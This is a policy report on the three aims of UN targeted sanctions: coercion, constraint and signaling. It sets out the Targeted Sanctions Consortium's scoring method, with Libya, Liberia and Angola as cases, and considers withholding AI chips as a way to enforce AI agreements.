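# Coercing, constraining and signaling: the three aims of targeted sanctions and what they imply for enforcing AI agreements

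## Targeted sanctions and the three aims they can serve

International sanctions are restrictions that states or international organizations (the senders) place on dealings with a party whose conduct they oppose (the target). Comprehensive sanctions cut off a whole economy, while targeted sanctions fall on chosen people, organizations, goods or sectors. A sender might freeze a general's bank accounts, for example, or ban the diamonds that a militia sells. *UN Targeted Sanctions*, a briefing from the UN Sanctions and Mediation Project, defines targeted sanctions by their purpose as well as their scope. Under this definition, a sender uses them to coerce a target into changing its behavior, to constrain it from engaging in a forbidden activity, or to signal that someone has violated an international norm.

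Coercion, constraint and signaling depend on different people and fail for different reasons, so whether sanctions "work" depends on the aim. For example, sanctions that never changed a ruler's mind may still have kept him from getting weapons.

### What a UN sanction is

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states, five of which are permanent members with a veto (the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia and France). Its power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council determines that a situation threatens or breaches international peace, it can act under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, such as "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", cutting transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic ties. A resolution passes with nine votes and no veto, and every UN member must then carry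 it out. Sanctions by a single state or a regional body such as the European Union do not bind every UN member, but according to *UN Targeted Sanctions*, they accompany about 90 percent of UN sanctions and precede about 70 percent.

To carry out the resolution, governments have to write the measure into national law, and banks, insurers, airlines and shipping firms then have to turn customers away. Sanctions on individuals need a further step. After the Council authorizes them in a resolution, someone, usually a sanctions committee made up of the Council's members, must designate the targets by putting their names on a list. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a research project that ran from 2009 to 2016 and built the main databases on UN targeted sanctions, codes authorization and designation separately and allows for episodes in which nobody was ever listed. Private firms can also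 widen a measure. A bank that cannot tell whether a payment would benefit a listed person may refuse all business with that person's country, a practice called de-risking.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) sorts these sanctions into six types, from the most discriminating to the closest to a comprehensive embargo.

| Type | What it restricts | Who feels it |
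|---|---|---|
| Individual and entity sanctions | The assets and travel of named people, companies or political parties | Those on the list |
| Diplomatic sanctions | Accredited staff, official travel, membership of intergovernmental organizations | One branch of government |
| Arms embargoes | Weapons, and "dual-use" goods that serve both civilian and weapons programs | Mainly the fighting forces |
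| Commodity sanctions | Trade in a product such as diamonds, timber or cocoa | The regions that live from it |
| Transport sanctions | International movement of the target's ships or aircraft | Much of the population |
| Core economic sanctions | Investment, banking services, oil | The broad population |

An asset freeze, the measure most important later in this report, prohibits anyone from moving a listed person's money or property or making new funds available to them, though the person still owns the frozen assets. A travel ban requires other states to refuse the person entry. Arms embargoes are the most common UN measure.

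### From the embargo on Iraq to targeted measures

In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with exceptions for medicine and some food. The embargo lasted until 2003, twelve years after the Gulf War. Iraq's economy depended on oil exports, and without that income the country could not afford to repair the power stations and water plants that wartime bombing had wrecked. Malnutrition and disease spread. There is no serious dispute that ordinary Iraqis bore most of the burden, but the death toll remains uncertain because the best-known estimate, half a million child deaths, came from survey data that later researchers judged the Iraqi government to have falsified.

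Saddam Hussein's government, meanwhile, stayed in power. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Iraq in the 1990s as an example of how authoritarian governments are good at making the losses from sanctions fall on their opponents while their supporters profit, and often come out stronger. The embargo on the whole country therefore hurt the people with the least say over Iraqi policy and gave the ruler a new way to reward loyalty.

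The Council last imposed comprehensive sanctions in 1994, in Haiti and the former Yugoslavia. Every new UN sanction since then has been targeted, although the embargo on Iraq lasted until 2003. The Council had already used targeted measures before 1994, placing an arms embargo on Somalia in January 1992 and measures on Libya the same year. Between 1998 and 2003, Switzerland, Germany and Sweden hosted expert talks on how to make such measures workable.

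Narrower sanctions still do damage. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's preliminary study of 56 episodes found harmful humanitarian effects in 39 percent and a rise in corruption and crime in 62 percent. An episode is a stretch of a sanctions regime in which the measures, targets and purpose stay the same. These figures do not separate the effect of UN measures from that of concurrent wars and other sanctions, but they are high enough that anyone designing sanctions should take such harm into account.

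### Galtung's "naive theory"

Most public argument about sanctions rests on an idea that the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung described and attacked in the 1960s. He studied Rhodesia, a British colony in southern Africa where Ian Smith's white minority government declared independence on November 11, 1965 rather than accept majority rule. Britain and the UN responded with sanctions. *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (Galtung, 1967) draws on interviews he held in January 1966, mostly with Rhodesian businessmen and with politicians from other African countries.

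In what Galtung called the "naive theory" of sanctions, the sender withholds trade, which shrinks the target's economy and makes its people suffer. Their suffering divides them from their leaders, or divides the leaders from one another, until the government gives in. If the theory is right, more economic pain should bring political change sooner. Galtung compared this with the reasoning behind attempts to bomb an enemy population into submission.

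Rhodesia gave Galtung grounds to doubt every link. Some trade continued despite the sanctions. By the estimates he cited, sanctions on Rhodesia's exports were 70 percent effective in West Germany, 45 percent in the United States and zero in South Africa, Malawi, the Congo and the Portuguese territories. The economy also adapted. Oil supplied only 27 percent of the country's energy, coal and hydropower supplied the rest, and the railways went back from diesel to steam. Galtung concluded that hardship may at first unite a society and divide it only much later, or never. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, put up posters of determined Rhodesians tightening their belts. Farmers, who leaned toward Smith, gained prestige because everyone now depended on them for food, while the bankers, lawyers and industrialists who opposed him lost influence.

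Galtung was writing while the sanctions were still in force, and he admitted that it was too early to know how they would end. Smith's government lasted until 1979, but by then it was also losing a guerrilla war, so its end does not show what sanctions alone achieved. In a 2026 review essay comparing the record of economic sanctions from 1949 to 2023, Schneider suggests that Galtung's pessimism was partly due to the poor results of sanctions during the Cold War. But he reads recent research as supporting Galtung's view that sanctions by multilateral organizations work better than those by a single state.

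In the naive theory, the chain of effects ends in a concession by the target, so anyone who accepts the theory will call a sanction a failure if no concession comes. Even critics of the theory tend to accept this test, arguing that the pain was too weak or fell on the wrong people. Large databases kept much of the same test. Nossal (1989) quotes Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who compiled the most widely used one, as confining themselves to "changes in the policies, capabilities or government of the target country". The word "capabilities" leaves some room for constraint. But the definition excludes effects on anyone other than the target, although Galtung himself had noted that senders can use sanctions to tell the world that they disapprove.

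### From lists of motives to three aims

Several authors had already objected that governments want more from sanctions than compliance. In 1979, James Barber divided the objectives of sanctions into those concerning the target's behavior, the sender's own standing and the wider international system. David Baldwin argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that senders pursue many goals and address many audiences at once, and that a sanction should be judged against the alternatives the sender actually had. James Lindsay, in *Trade Sanctions as Policy Instruments* (1986), listed five goals: compliance, subversion of the target government, deterrence, international symbolism and domestic symbolism.

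Lists of this kind record what a government hopes sanctions will achieve, but they explain less about how sanctions could achieve it, and two items may depend on the same mechanism. The political scientist Francesco Giumelli cut the number to three by classifying sanctions according to how they influence their target. His book *Coercing, Constraining, Signalling* (2011) tested this typology on the sanctions that the UN and the EU had imposed since the Cold War. His earlier article, *Bringing Effectiveness into the Debate* (2010), summarizes the three types. A coercive sanction imposes a bearable burden and offers relief in exchange for compliance. A constraining sanction limits what the target can do. A signaling sanction sends a message to audiences at home or abroad.

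Giumelli noted that a signal may also change the target's behavior, but not through material loss, a point that later users of the scheme sometimes miss. The types differ in how they work, so a change of behavior does not by itself prove coercion. In the same article, he assigned a single type to each of 22 sanctions that the EU had imposed on its own authority, and counted 3 as coercion, 8 as constraint and 11 as signaling. If he sorted them correctly, a test that looks only for concessions would have been the wrong test for 19 of the 22.

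The Consortium adopted the typology with two changes. First, Giumelli had assigned each case one main purpose, although he recognized that a real case may serve all three with varying intensity. The Consortium allows for several purposes at once and tracks them episode by episode, since a sanctions regime such as the one on Somalia can outlive its original purpose and even its original targets. Second, it broadened signaling to include stigmatizing, which means marking a violator as such in the eyes of others. In its preliminary study, all 56 episodes signaled at least one norm, which suggests that UN sanctions send a signal whether or not anyone planned it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that, when the aims were scored separately, constraint and signaling succeeded 27 percent of the time and coercion 10 percent.

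### How each aim works

**Coercion** works only if the target decides to comply. The sender makes a demand, such as joining peace talks or handing over a suspect, and penalizes refusal. The target's leaders must understand the demand, be able to meet it, and conclude that they would be better off doing so. That conclusion depends on how severe the sanction is and whether they expect it to be lifted after they comply.

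A small calculation makes the point. Let V be what the target gains by carrying on as before and S the cost of the sanctions. Let p be the chance that the sanctions stay in force if the target refuses, and q the chance that they stay in force even if it complies. Refusing is then worth V − pS and complying is worth −qS, so compliance pays only if

(p − q) × S > V.

If V is 4, S is 10, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the left side is 8 and the target should give way. If the target doubts that the sender will lift the sanctions and puts q at 0.6, the left side falls to 3 and the target should hold out, even though the sanctions hurt just as much. When p and q are equal, sanctions won't make the target give way, however painful they are. A sender that wants to coerce therefore needs a credible promise to lift the sanctions as well as a credible threat to continue them.

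Libya in the 1990s fits this pattern. The Council had imposed sanctions to make Muammar Gaddafi's government surrender suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The demand was narrow enough to meet, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk credit the promise to suspend the sanctions with the diplomatic breakthrough. They also note that coercion can succeed before any sanction exists. The threat of sanctions reportedly influenced Yemeni president Saleh's decision to step down in 2012 and South Sudanese president Kiir's decision to sign a peace agreement in 2015.

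The calculation simplifies by treating the target as a single decision-maker weighing its losses. In an autocracy, the relevant S is the ruler's loss, which may be much smaller than the country's. V can also be very large. Officials whose lives may be in danger if they comply will gamble on the sanctions failing, and a movement whose legitimacy depends on a cause will endure heavy losses before abandoning it. Against such targets, the sender may do better with a plan that doesn't depend on their choosing to comply.

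**Constraint** does not depend on the target's willingness to comply, so the sender need not promise to lift the sanctions or even make a demand. The sender identifies something a forbidden activity needs, such as money, technical knowledge, parts or weapons, and gets whoever controls it to refuse to supply it. This is called denial, and it is the usual means of constraint. If the refusals hold and the target cannot find an affordable substitute, the activity slows down, becomes more expensive or has to take another form. The sender needs cooperation only from third parties such as banks, manufacturers and transit states, whose refusals have the same effect whether the target is defiant or ready to give up.

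A target that does not consent to a constraint can still respond by buying through front companies, third countries or the black market, or by stockpiling before the measure begins. An embargo on new supplies does not affect existing stocks. Giumelli observes that an arms embargo at the start of a war may even favor the aggressor, who has had time to arm, by freezing the balance of weapons in his favor. Constraint therefore comes in degrees and seldom stops an activity outright. For asset freezes, Giumelli proposes delay as an indicator, meaning the difference between when something happened and when it would have happened without the freeze. This is a sensible measure, though it requires guessing when the event would otherwise have happened.

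Successful constraint can contribute to coercion. A rebel group that cannot buy arms may lose ground, which may make a negotiated settlement more attractive to it. The mechanisms are still distinct. In this example, the lack of arms affects the fighting first, and only the later decision to negotiate depends on the rebels' judgment. The evidence needs a closer look to establish how clearly the aims can be separated in practice.

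In **signaling**, the sender names a norm and its violator in terms that others can understand. A sanction makes this statement more credible than a diplomatic protest would because the sender's own firms lose business too. For the signal to work, others must notice it and adjust by avoiding the violator, dropping their own plans to break the norm, or supporting the norm.

Sanctions can send a signal to audiences other than the target. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium includes among these the public in the sending countries, neighboring states, a global audience, and regional bodies such as the African Union that are already at work in a conflict and want international backing. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe EU sanctions on Iran as partly a message to allies, meant to keep them from escalating to military force.

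Shame is a minor part of the mechanism, because most targets do not share the norm they have broken and feel no guilt when it is read out. Stigma can work without guilt because it depends on how other people treat the target, which the sender cannot control. Where the relevant community admires the target, a listing may raise his standing, much as the belt-tightening posters turned an embargo into a source of pride in Salisbury. The sender can control how clear its message is, but Security Council members often settle on vague wording in order to agree at all. *UN Targeted Sanctions* also describes lists of demands that keep growing, which frustrates the UN mediators who have to negotiate with the targets.

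### One asset freeze, three aims

Freezing the assets of a businessman who sends money to a terrorist group can serve all three aims. A Security Council committee puts his name on a list, governments pass the order on, and his banks block his accounts. If he wants his money back badly enough, he may stop the payments and ask to come off the list, in which case the freeze has coerced him. If he remains devoted to the cause, the blocked money still cannot reach the group. This constrains the group, which can do less than before if it has no other donor of the same size, even though it may never have appeared in the businessman's file. The listing also signals to his neighbors and business partners that the UN regards him as a financier of terrorism, and they keep away from him. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that some of the financiers whom the Council listed felt no shame, because they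 thought their cause just, but were still shunned by their neighbors.

The three aims place competing demands on the design of sanctions. Warning a target beforehand gives him a chance to stop, which helps coercion, but also a chance to move his money, which defeats constraint. A way off the list matters a lot for coercion but hardly matters for blocking funds. The case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed under the UN's counter-terrorism sanctions, shows what happens without one. The EU froze his assets to comply with the listing, and he went to court. Giumelli recounts that in September 2008 the European Court of Justice found that the EU had violated his right to be heard, including his right to know the reasons for the listing, and gave it three months to fix the procedure or release the assets. The ruling was about rights, but it also exposes a weakness in using asset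 freezes to coerce, because a target who doesn't know why he was listed can't know what he would have to stop doing to be removed. This did not weaken the constraint or the signal, since his money was still frozen and his name was still public. At the end of 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list.

### Compute as something a sender could withhold

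Sanctions that aim at denial have traditionally cut off money and weapons. For AI, they can also cut off compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Most compute comes from AI chips, processors descended from graphics cards that carry out vast numbers of multiplications in parallel, the kind of arithmetic a neural network consists of. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months. Chips are easier to withhold than software, which can be copied and sent across borders instantly, because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, using lithography machines for the finest circuits that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Two South Korean firms and one American firm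 supply nearly all the specialized memory the chips need. A handful of governments therefore have legal authority over companies whose refusal to sell would leave a buyer with no comparable source for large numbers of the best chips, although chips the buyer already owns would keep running.

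## How the Consortium identified aims and scored results

Sanctions can aim to coerce, constrain or signal, so looking for a concession isn't enough to tell whether they worked. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium gave its researchers a fixed procedure for judging this. They split each sanctions regime into episodes and identified the aims of each one. They then scored how far events had gone the way the Security Council wanted and how much UN sanctions had contributed, and combined the two scores into a verdict of effective, mixed or ineffective. A government that withholds weapons, money or chips can use the same procedure to judge whether doing so worked. Anyone quoting the Consortium's percentages also needs to understand the procedure, because some of them are easy to misread.

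### The project and its data

Thomas Biersteker of the Graduate Institute in Geneva and Sue Eckert of Brown University directed the project. It began in October 2009 with a workshop in Geneva to develop a common research framework. Sixteen teams in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America then studied the sanctions regimes, with money from the Swiss, British and Canadian governments. The teams included academics, officials and former members of UN expert panels, which investigate whether states are carrying out the Council's sanctions. Giumelli took part, as did Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the 2007 edition of Hufbauer and Schott's study.

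By April 2012, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium had preliminary data on 56 episodes from sixteen regimes, with more than 280 variables for each episode. It had left out the sanctions on Iraq, Rwanda, Lebanon, and Eritrea and Ethiopia because some were limited in scope, fieldwork on others was difficult, and money was short. According to the Graduate Institute, the finished database covers every UN targeted sanction from 1991 on, in 23 regimes and 63 episodes. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues reported the findings in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (2013), and a book followed in 2016.

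Most of the variables are simple entries, such as whether a Council vote was unanimous, but the effectiveness scores depend on researchers' judgment. The Consortium warned in 2012 that such databases consist of "thousands of semi-subjective judgments made by researchers", and described its evidence on implementation, impact and evasion as largely anecdotal.

### Splitting a regime into episodes

By 2012, the UN sanctions on Somalia had been in force for more than twenty years and had changed so much that a single score would mean very little. Under the Consortium's codebook, a new episode begins when the Security Council changes the type of sanction, the targets or the purpose, or when enforcement changes significantly. A dramatic change on the ground can also start an episode, but coders generally waited for a new resolution.

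The 2012 report presents one successful episode for each aim, and each episode began with a different kind of change in the Council's policy. In Liberia in May 2003, the Council banned timber exports and shifted its focus from the war in neighboring Sierra Leone to the fighting in Liberia itself. In Angola in January 1999, it kept its existing sanctions on the rebel army UNITA but put much more effort into enforcing them. In Libya in April 1999, it suspended its sanctions.

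The database excludes comprehensive sanctions. When the Council moved from targeted to comprehensive sanctions in Haiti and the former Yugoslavia, coders treated the targeted regime as finished and did not score what followed.

These boundaries affect the percentages, because each episode counts once regardless of its length. The Libyan episode lasted 53 months and the Liberian one about seven and a half months. A regime that the Council often amends also has more weight in the percentages than one it leaves unchanged.

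### Reading the aims from the resolution and the design

For each episode, coders answered three yes-or-no questions, one per aim.

Coders recorded coercion (variable 48 in the codebook) if the resolution made a specific demand of a target, such as to stop doing something or join peace talks. For constraint (variable 49), they looked at the design of the measures as well as the text. The choice of people and sectors often shows what the Council wanted to cut off. If the Council bans exports of the timber that pays for a militia, for example, the purpose is fairly plain even if the resolution doesn't state it. For signaling (variable 50), coders used the text, the choice of targets and the design, and considered how clearly the Council had communicated the norm and how stigmatized the target felt. Finally, they named one of the three as the principal aim (variable 51).

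Each aim can have its own target. The codebook lists twelve possible targets, including a whole government, its leaders, a rebel faction, family members, people who facilitate the forbidden activity, and regional or global audiences. Coders marked all that applied and then chose a primary target. In the Angolan episode, for instance, the Council wanted to coerce and constrain UNITA, but it also intended the stigma for UNITA's supporters in other African countries, including heads of state.

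This method relies on public evidence, so an outsider can repeat it and disagree on specific grounds. It cannot detect aims that Council members kept to themselves. It also takes demands at face value, so if diplomats put a demand in a resolution that they don't expect the target to meet, the episode still counts as an attempt at coercion, and probably as a failed one. Sanction designers can avoid this confusion by writing down at the start which aims the measure has and which comes first. The Consortium puts these two questions at the top of its checklist for designers.

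### Scoring the outcome

The coders next gave each aim an outcome score from 1 to 5. The table closely follows the codebook's wording, with small cuts.

| Score | Coercion | Constraint | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant change in behavior; the target ignores the resolution or is completely intransigent | No discernible constraints on the target | Norm not articulated, no stigma, or clear evidence that the target gained legitimacy |
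| 2 | The target agrees to a process or negotiates, which could settle the dispute or merely delay it or change the terms of debate | Cost increases that the target can manage; sanctions are largely a nuisance, perhaps because evasion is easy | Norm poorly articulated (for example, too many norms at once), limited stigma, possible gain in legitimacy |
| 3 | Accommodation or significant concessions to resolve the dispute | Slight cost increases, shown by trade diverted through third countries, or by delayed or less frequent forbidden activity | Norm articulated, some stigma |
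| 4 | The target meets most objectives of the resolution or approximates its core purposes, not necessarily on the original terms | Cost increases, minor changes of strategy, or a statement that the target may be in financial, material or logistical difficulty | Norm articulated, target strongly stigmatized |
| 5 | The target meets all the principal objectives of the resolution | Significant cost increases, changes of strategy, or a statement that the target is in such difficulty | Norm clearly articulated, target fully stigmatized, isolated or both |

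The coercion score records what the target did, whatever its reasons, so a government that gives in because it is losing a war gets the same outcome score as one that gives in because of an asset freeze. The constraint score depends more on degree, since a 4 and a 5 differ mainly in whether the coder considers the target's costs and changes of strategy minor or significant. For signaling, the Consortium treated the international community as the main audience and noted that scores would differ for other audiences. A listing that isolates a warlord abroad may therefore score 5 even if it makes him more popular at home.

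All three scales run from 1 to 5, but the same score can reflect different degrees of success. A 4 for coercion means that the Council got most of what it demanded, while a 4 for constraint can mean that the target faces higher costs and has slightly changed its plans.

### Scoring the contribution of UN sanctions

The outcome score does not show whether sanctions contributed to the outcome. The UN never relied on sanctions alone in the 56 episodes in the preliminary data. Diplomatic negotiations accompanied sanctions in more than 90 percent of episodes, peacekeepers in 59 percent, some use of military force in 55 percent and international tribunals in 46 percent.

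Coders therefore gave each aim a second score, from 0 to 5, for the contribution of UN sanctions:

- **0, negative:** the target regime grew stronger or increased its forbidden activity.
- **1, none:** the coder could discern no contribution.
- **2, minor:** other measures appear to have mattered most.
- **3, modest:** sanctions reinforced other measures.
- **4, major:** sanctions appear necessary but not sufficient, or the target acknowledged their effect to some extent.
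- **5, significant:** UN sanctions were the single most important factor.

To choose a score, the coders listed all the other pressures on the target at the time. The codebook has separate entries for sanctions by single states and regional organizations, threats of force, limited strikes, naval blockades, criminal courts, cyber-sabotage and targeted assassinations, among others. The coders then looked for statements by the target about the UN sanctions and considered whether sanctions of that kind could plausibly have served the aim. The Consortium called this the hardest part of the analysis. It requires a guess about what would have happened without the sanctions.

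A score of 4 can rest on an analyst's judgment that the outcome would not have occurred without the sanctions, or on an admission by the target. An admission shows that the sanctions hurt the target, but not that they were necessary for the outcome.

### Combining the two scores

Let O be the outcome score and C the contribution score. The verdict for each aim is then

- effective if O ≥ 4 and C ≥ 3,
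- mixed if O = 3 and C ≥ 3,
- ineffective in every other case.

The rule sets a high threshold for the outcome but a much lower one for the sanctions' contribution to it. A sanction can count as effective even if it only reinforced other measures, so what the Consortium counts as a success is often the success of a whole policy in which sanctions were useful.

The five outcome scores and six contribution scores give 30 possible combinations. Six count as effective, three as mixed and 21 as ineffective. The ineffective group includes cases that call for very different responses. Some targets ignored the Council altogether, so the policy failed. Others met every demand for reasons unrelated to sanctions (O = 5, C = 1), so the policy succeeded but the sanctions may have been unnecessary. In other cases, the sanctions did harm by strengthening the regime they were supposed to weaken (C = 0).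 Anyone using the method for a single case should therefore report both scores as well as the verdict.

### Libya, April 1999 to September 2003

The Consortium's example of effective coercion is the third episode of the first UN sanctions regime on Libya. In August 1998, the Council accepted a compromise over the two men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Britain and the United States had wanted to try them in their own courts. Under Resolution 1192, a Scottish court would try them in the Netherlands instead, and the Council would suspend its sanctions once they were there. The episode began when Libya handed them over on April 5, 1999, and the Council suspended its arms embargo, flight ban, diplomatic restrictions, asset freeze and ban on equipment for the oil industry. It ended on September 12, 2003, when the Council formally terminated the sanctions.

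The Targeted Sanctions Consortium lists two aims for the Council's sanctions on Libya. One was to coerce Libya into surrendering the suspects, paying compensation and renouncing terrorism, and the other was to signal a norm against state-sponsored terrorism. The Consortium doesn't list constraint, which makes sense because a suspended embargo doesn't keep anything from the target.

The outcome score for coercion is 4. Libya gave up the suspects, who were then tried, and it paid compensation and renounced terrorism, but the terms differed from those in the Council's original resolutions. If Libya had sent the men to Scotland or the United States as first demanded, a 5 would have been easier to defend. The Consortium's summary gives no contribution score for this episode, but it rates the coercion effective, which requires a contribution score of at least 3.

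The case also shows that the choice of when an episode begins affects what its score measures. Libya made its best-known concession, surrendering the suspects, on the first day of an episode in which the sanctions were suspended, so the pressure that led to it belonged to the previous episode. Over the next four years, Libya had to settle the remaining demands while no UN sanctions were in force. Its incentives were the prospect of ending the sanctions permanently and the risk that the Council would reimpose them. If the score reflects the effect of sanctions in those years, that effect came more from this promise and threat than from any current loss of trade. This fits the condition for coercion given earlier, in which the target compares its prospects after complying with its prospects after refusing.

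### Liberia, May to December 2003

The Consortium's example of constraint is the fourth episode in Liberia. President Charles Taylor had been backing armed groups in Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire. By March 2003, rebels supported by Guinea had come within ten kilometers of Monrovia, the Liberian capital. On May 6, the Council adopted Resolution 1478, which banned the export of logs and timber and added names to the list of people barred from travel. Liberia was already under an arms embargo and a ban on rough diamond exports.

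The Consortium finds all three aims here. The Council wanted to coerce the government and the main rebel group into ceasefire talks, to constrain the government's support for armed groups in neighboring countries, and to signal that the government was destabilizing the region. The design of the sanctions supports the constraining aim in particular, since revenue from timber and diamonds could pay for weapons.

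In June, while Taylor was at peace talks in Ghana, a UN-backed court in Sierra Leone indicted him for war crimes. In a ceasefire agreement on June 17, he committed to leave power. He went into exile in Nigeria in August, West African peacekeepers arrived to keep the rebels from overrunning the capital, and a transitional government took office in October.

The Consortium scored the constraint outcome as 5, the highest possible. Its main evidence is a complaint by Taylor, who said that the arms embargo had denied Liberians the right to defend themselves and that the timber sanctions had starved the country of revenue. "Something as simple as a toothpick cannot be exported from Liberia," he said. The Consortium scored the sanctions' contribution as 4, because Taylor acknowledged their effect but other pressures also played a part, including the rebel advance, Nigerian diplomacy and the prospect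 of intervention by West African troops and a small number of US Marines. Together, the two scores give a verdict of "effective".

The 4 for contribution seems reasonable, since it allows for the part played by the rebel army outside the capital. The 5 for the outcome is easier to dispute. Taylor's complaint is good evidence that he had less money, although a ruler losing power has reason to blame foreigners. It is weaker evidence about his support for armed groups abroad, which the Council wanted to stop. He also left power only three months after the Council adopted the timber ban, so the ban's effect is hard to separate from that of his military collapse.

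The Consortium's example for signaling, the fourth Angolan episode, rests on better evidence. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's sanctions committee on Angola, set up expert panels that publicly named neighboring heads of state for undermining the sanctions on UNITA. The Consortium scored the signal 5 because the norm was clear and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, was thoroughly isolated. It scored the sanctions' contribution 4 because diplomatic pressure had also mattered. Savimbi's death during a government offensive in 2002 ended the war but is irrelevant to the signaling score.

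### The preliminary results and their denominators

The Consortium published its 2012 results as percentages and gave only some of the underlying counts. Reconstructing the rest gives the following table.

| Aim | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective | Episodes with this aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 6 (13%) | 12 (26%) | 29 (62%) | 47 |
| Constraint | 22 (42%) | 8 (15%) | 23 (43%) | 53 |
| Signaling | 24 (43%) | 18 (32%) | 14 (25%) | 56 |

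The published counts are the three in the "effective" column and the 29 failures of coercion. The others follow from the percentages. Coercion failed in 62 percent of the episodes where it was an aim, so the total must be 47, because 29 is 63 percent of 46 and 60 percent of 48. The same reasoning gives a total of 53 for constraint. The total for signaling must be 56 because every episode signaled a norm. Nine episodes therefore had no coercive aim and three had no constraining aim. The Libyan episode was presumably one of those three.

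The overall success rate of 31 percent uses a different denominator. The Consortium added the 6, 22 and 24 successes to get 52 and divided by 168, which is 56 episodes times three aims. But by the reconstruction above, the episodes had only 156 aims in total, so the calculation counts 12 attempts that never took place as unsuccessful. Without them, the rate is 52 out of 156, or 33 percent.

One episode can contribute up to three successes, so neither figure is the share of episodes in which sanctions worked. Sanctions succeeded in signaling in 24 of the 56 episodes, or 43 percent, so at least that many episodes succeeded in some aim. The figures' rough agreement with older databases, in which sanctions worked about a third of the time, means little because those databases mixed targeted with comprehensive sanctions and mostly measured policy changes by the target. The closest counterpart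 in the Consortium's data is the 13 percent success rate for coercion.

The samples are also small. Two more successes would have raised the rate for coercion from 13 to 17 percent. A designer can conclude from the 2012 data that coercion seldom worked, but a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of episodes may result from how a coder scored one or two cases.

### Why the final results were lower

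In the final data, every rate is lower.

| | Preliminary, 2012 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 16 | 23 |
| Episodes | 56 | 63 |
| Coercion effective | 13% | 10% |
| Constraint effective | 42% | 27% |
| Signaling effective | 43% | 27% |
| Overall | 31% | 22% |

The three rates by aim are from Biersteker and van Bergeijk, and the overall figure is from *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018).

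The seven added episodes cannot account for most of the fall, even if all of them failed. If they had all failed and the first 56 had kept their scores, constraint would have dropped to 22 successes out of 60, or 37 percent, and signaling to 24 out of 63, or 38 percent. The actual figure for both is 27 percent, which means no more than 17 successes among at most 63 episodes. The number of successes therefore fell by at least five for constraint and at least seven for signaling, and adding episodes cannot reduce that number.

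A stricter rule doesn't explain the change either, because the 2012 report and the later codebook both require an outcome of 4 or 5 and a contribution of at least 3. The Consortium must therefore have changed its judgments, by lowering some scores or by redrawing episodes so that several earlier successes merged or disappeared. There is some sign of redrawing, since the 2012 report lists the sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban as a single regime, while the codebook refers to that regime as split. But lower scores probably account for much of the change, since the Consortium said in 2012 that its coding was initial and subject to review.

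Coercion's success rate changed least. Seven more failures would have lowered it from 6 out of 47 to 6 out of 54, or 11 percent, which is close to the final 10 percent. Most of the revision therefore affected constraint and signaling, whose scales leave more to the coder's judgment. The ranking of the aims did not change. Constraint succeeded a little over three times as often as coercion in 2012, and a little under three times as often in the final data. The success rates themselves are much less certain than the ranking. The final figures are the better starting estimate for a new sanction, but even they are approximate.

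The final overall rate also appears to use a better denominator, most likely the number of aims that the episodes actually had. If the Consortium had again multiplied the number of episodes by three, there would have been 189 possible successes. Rates of 10, 27 and 27 percent allow at most 40 actual successes, or 21 percent, so the published 22 percent must come from a smaller denominator. The fair comparison is therefore between 33 percent in 2012 and 22 percent at the end, a fall of about a third.

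The written case studies receive yearly updates, but the scored database dates from 2013, according to *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*, a page from the Graduate Institute's Global Governance Centre. The center planned to update the database in 2025–26 with a research network at Ghent University, but in August 2026 the page still listed the update as forthcoming. The published scores therefore stop before the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, which defenders of coercive sanctions often cite as a success.

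## Whether constraining is really easier than coercing

The Consortium judged constraint effective in 27 percent of the episodes where it was an aim, and coercion in 10 percent. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) reports 16 successes for constraint and 5 for coercion, which at those rates implies about 59 and 50 attempts. Eleven extra successes are weak evidence for a general rule that designers should take things away from a target rather than try to change its mind, and part of the gap comes from how the Consortium defined success.

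### Different thresholds for success

Coercion counts as a success only if the target meets most demands, while constraint can count as one if the target faces higher costs and makes minor changes of strategy. A militia that pays more for smuggled rifles and attacks a little less often may therefore count as constrained. If the same militia makes significant concessions but leaves most demands unmet, the outcome scores a 3 for coercion, and the verdict is "mixed" at best.

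One way to correct for this is to count constraint as successful only when an episode scores a 5. The published totals group the 4s and 5s together, but the database records a score for every episode, so anyone who has it can run the test. The stricter standard could only lower constraint's success rate. If ten of the sixteen successes were 4s, the rate would drop to 6 out of 59, or 10 percent, the same as coercion's current rate. Requiring a 5 for coercion would lower that rate too, since even the Libyan episode that the Consortium chose as its example of success scored a 4.

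The published totals do allow the opposite test, lowering the threshold for coercion. The second row of this table also counts "mixed" episodes, those with an outcome score of 3, as successes. Both rows require a contribution score of at least 3.

| Outcome required | Coercion, 2012 | Constraint, 2012 | Coercion, final | Constraint, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 13% | 42% | 10% | 27% |
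| 3, 4 or 5 | 38% | 57% | 20% | 44% |

With the same numerical threshold for both aims, constraint still succeeds much more often than coercion. But if a significant concession is worth about as much to the sender as a rise in the target's costs, the right comparison is between coercion in the second row and constraint in the first. That removes most of the gap, leaving coercion at 38 percent and constraint at 42 percent in the 2012 data, and at 20 and 27 percent in the final data.

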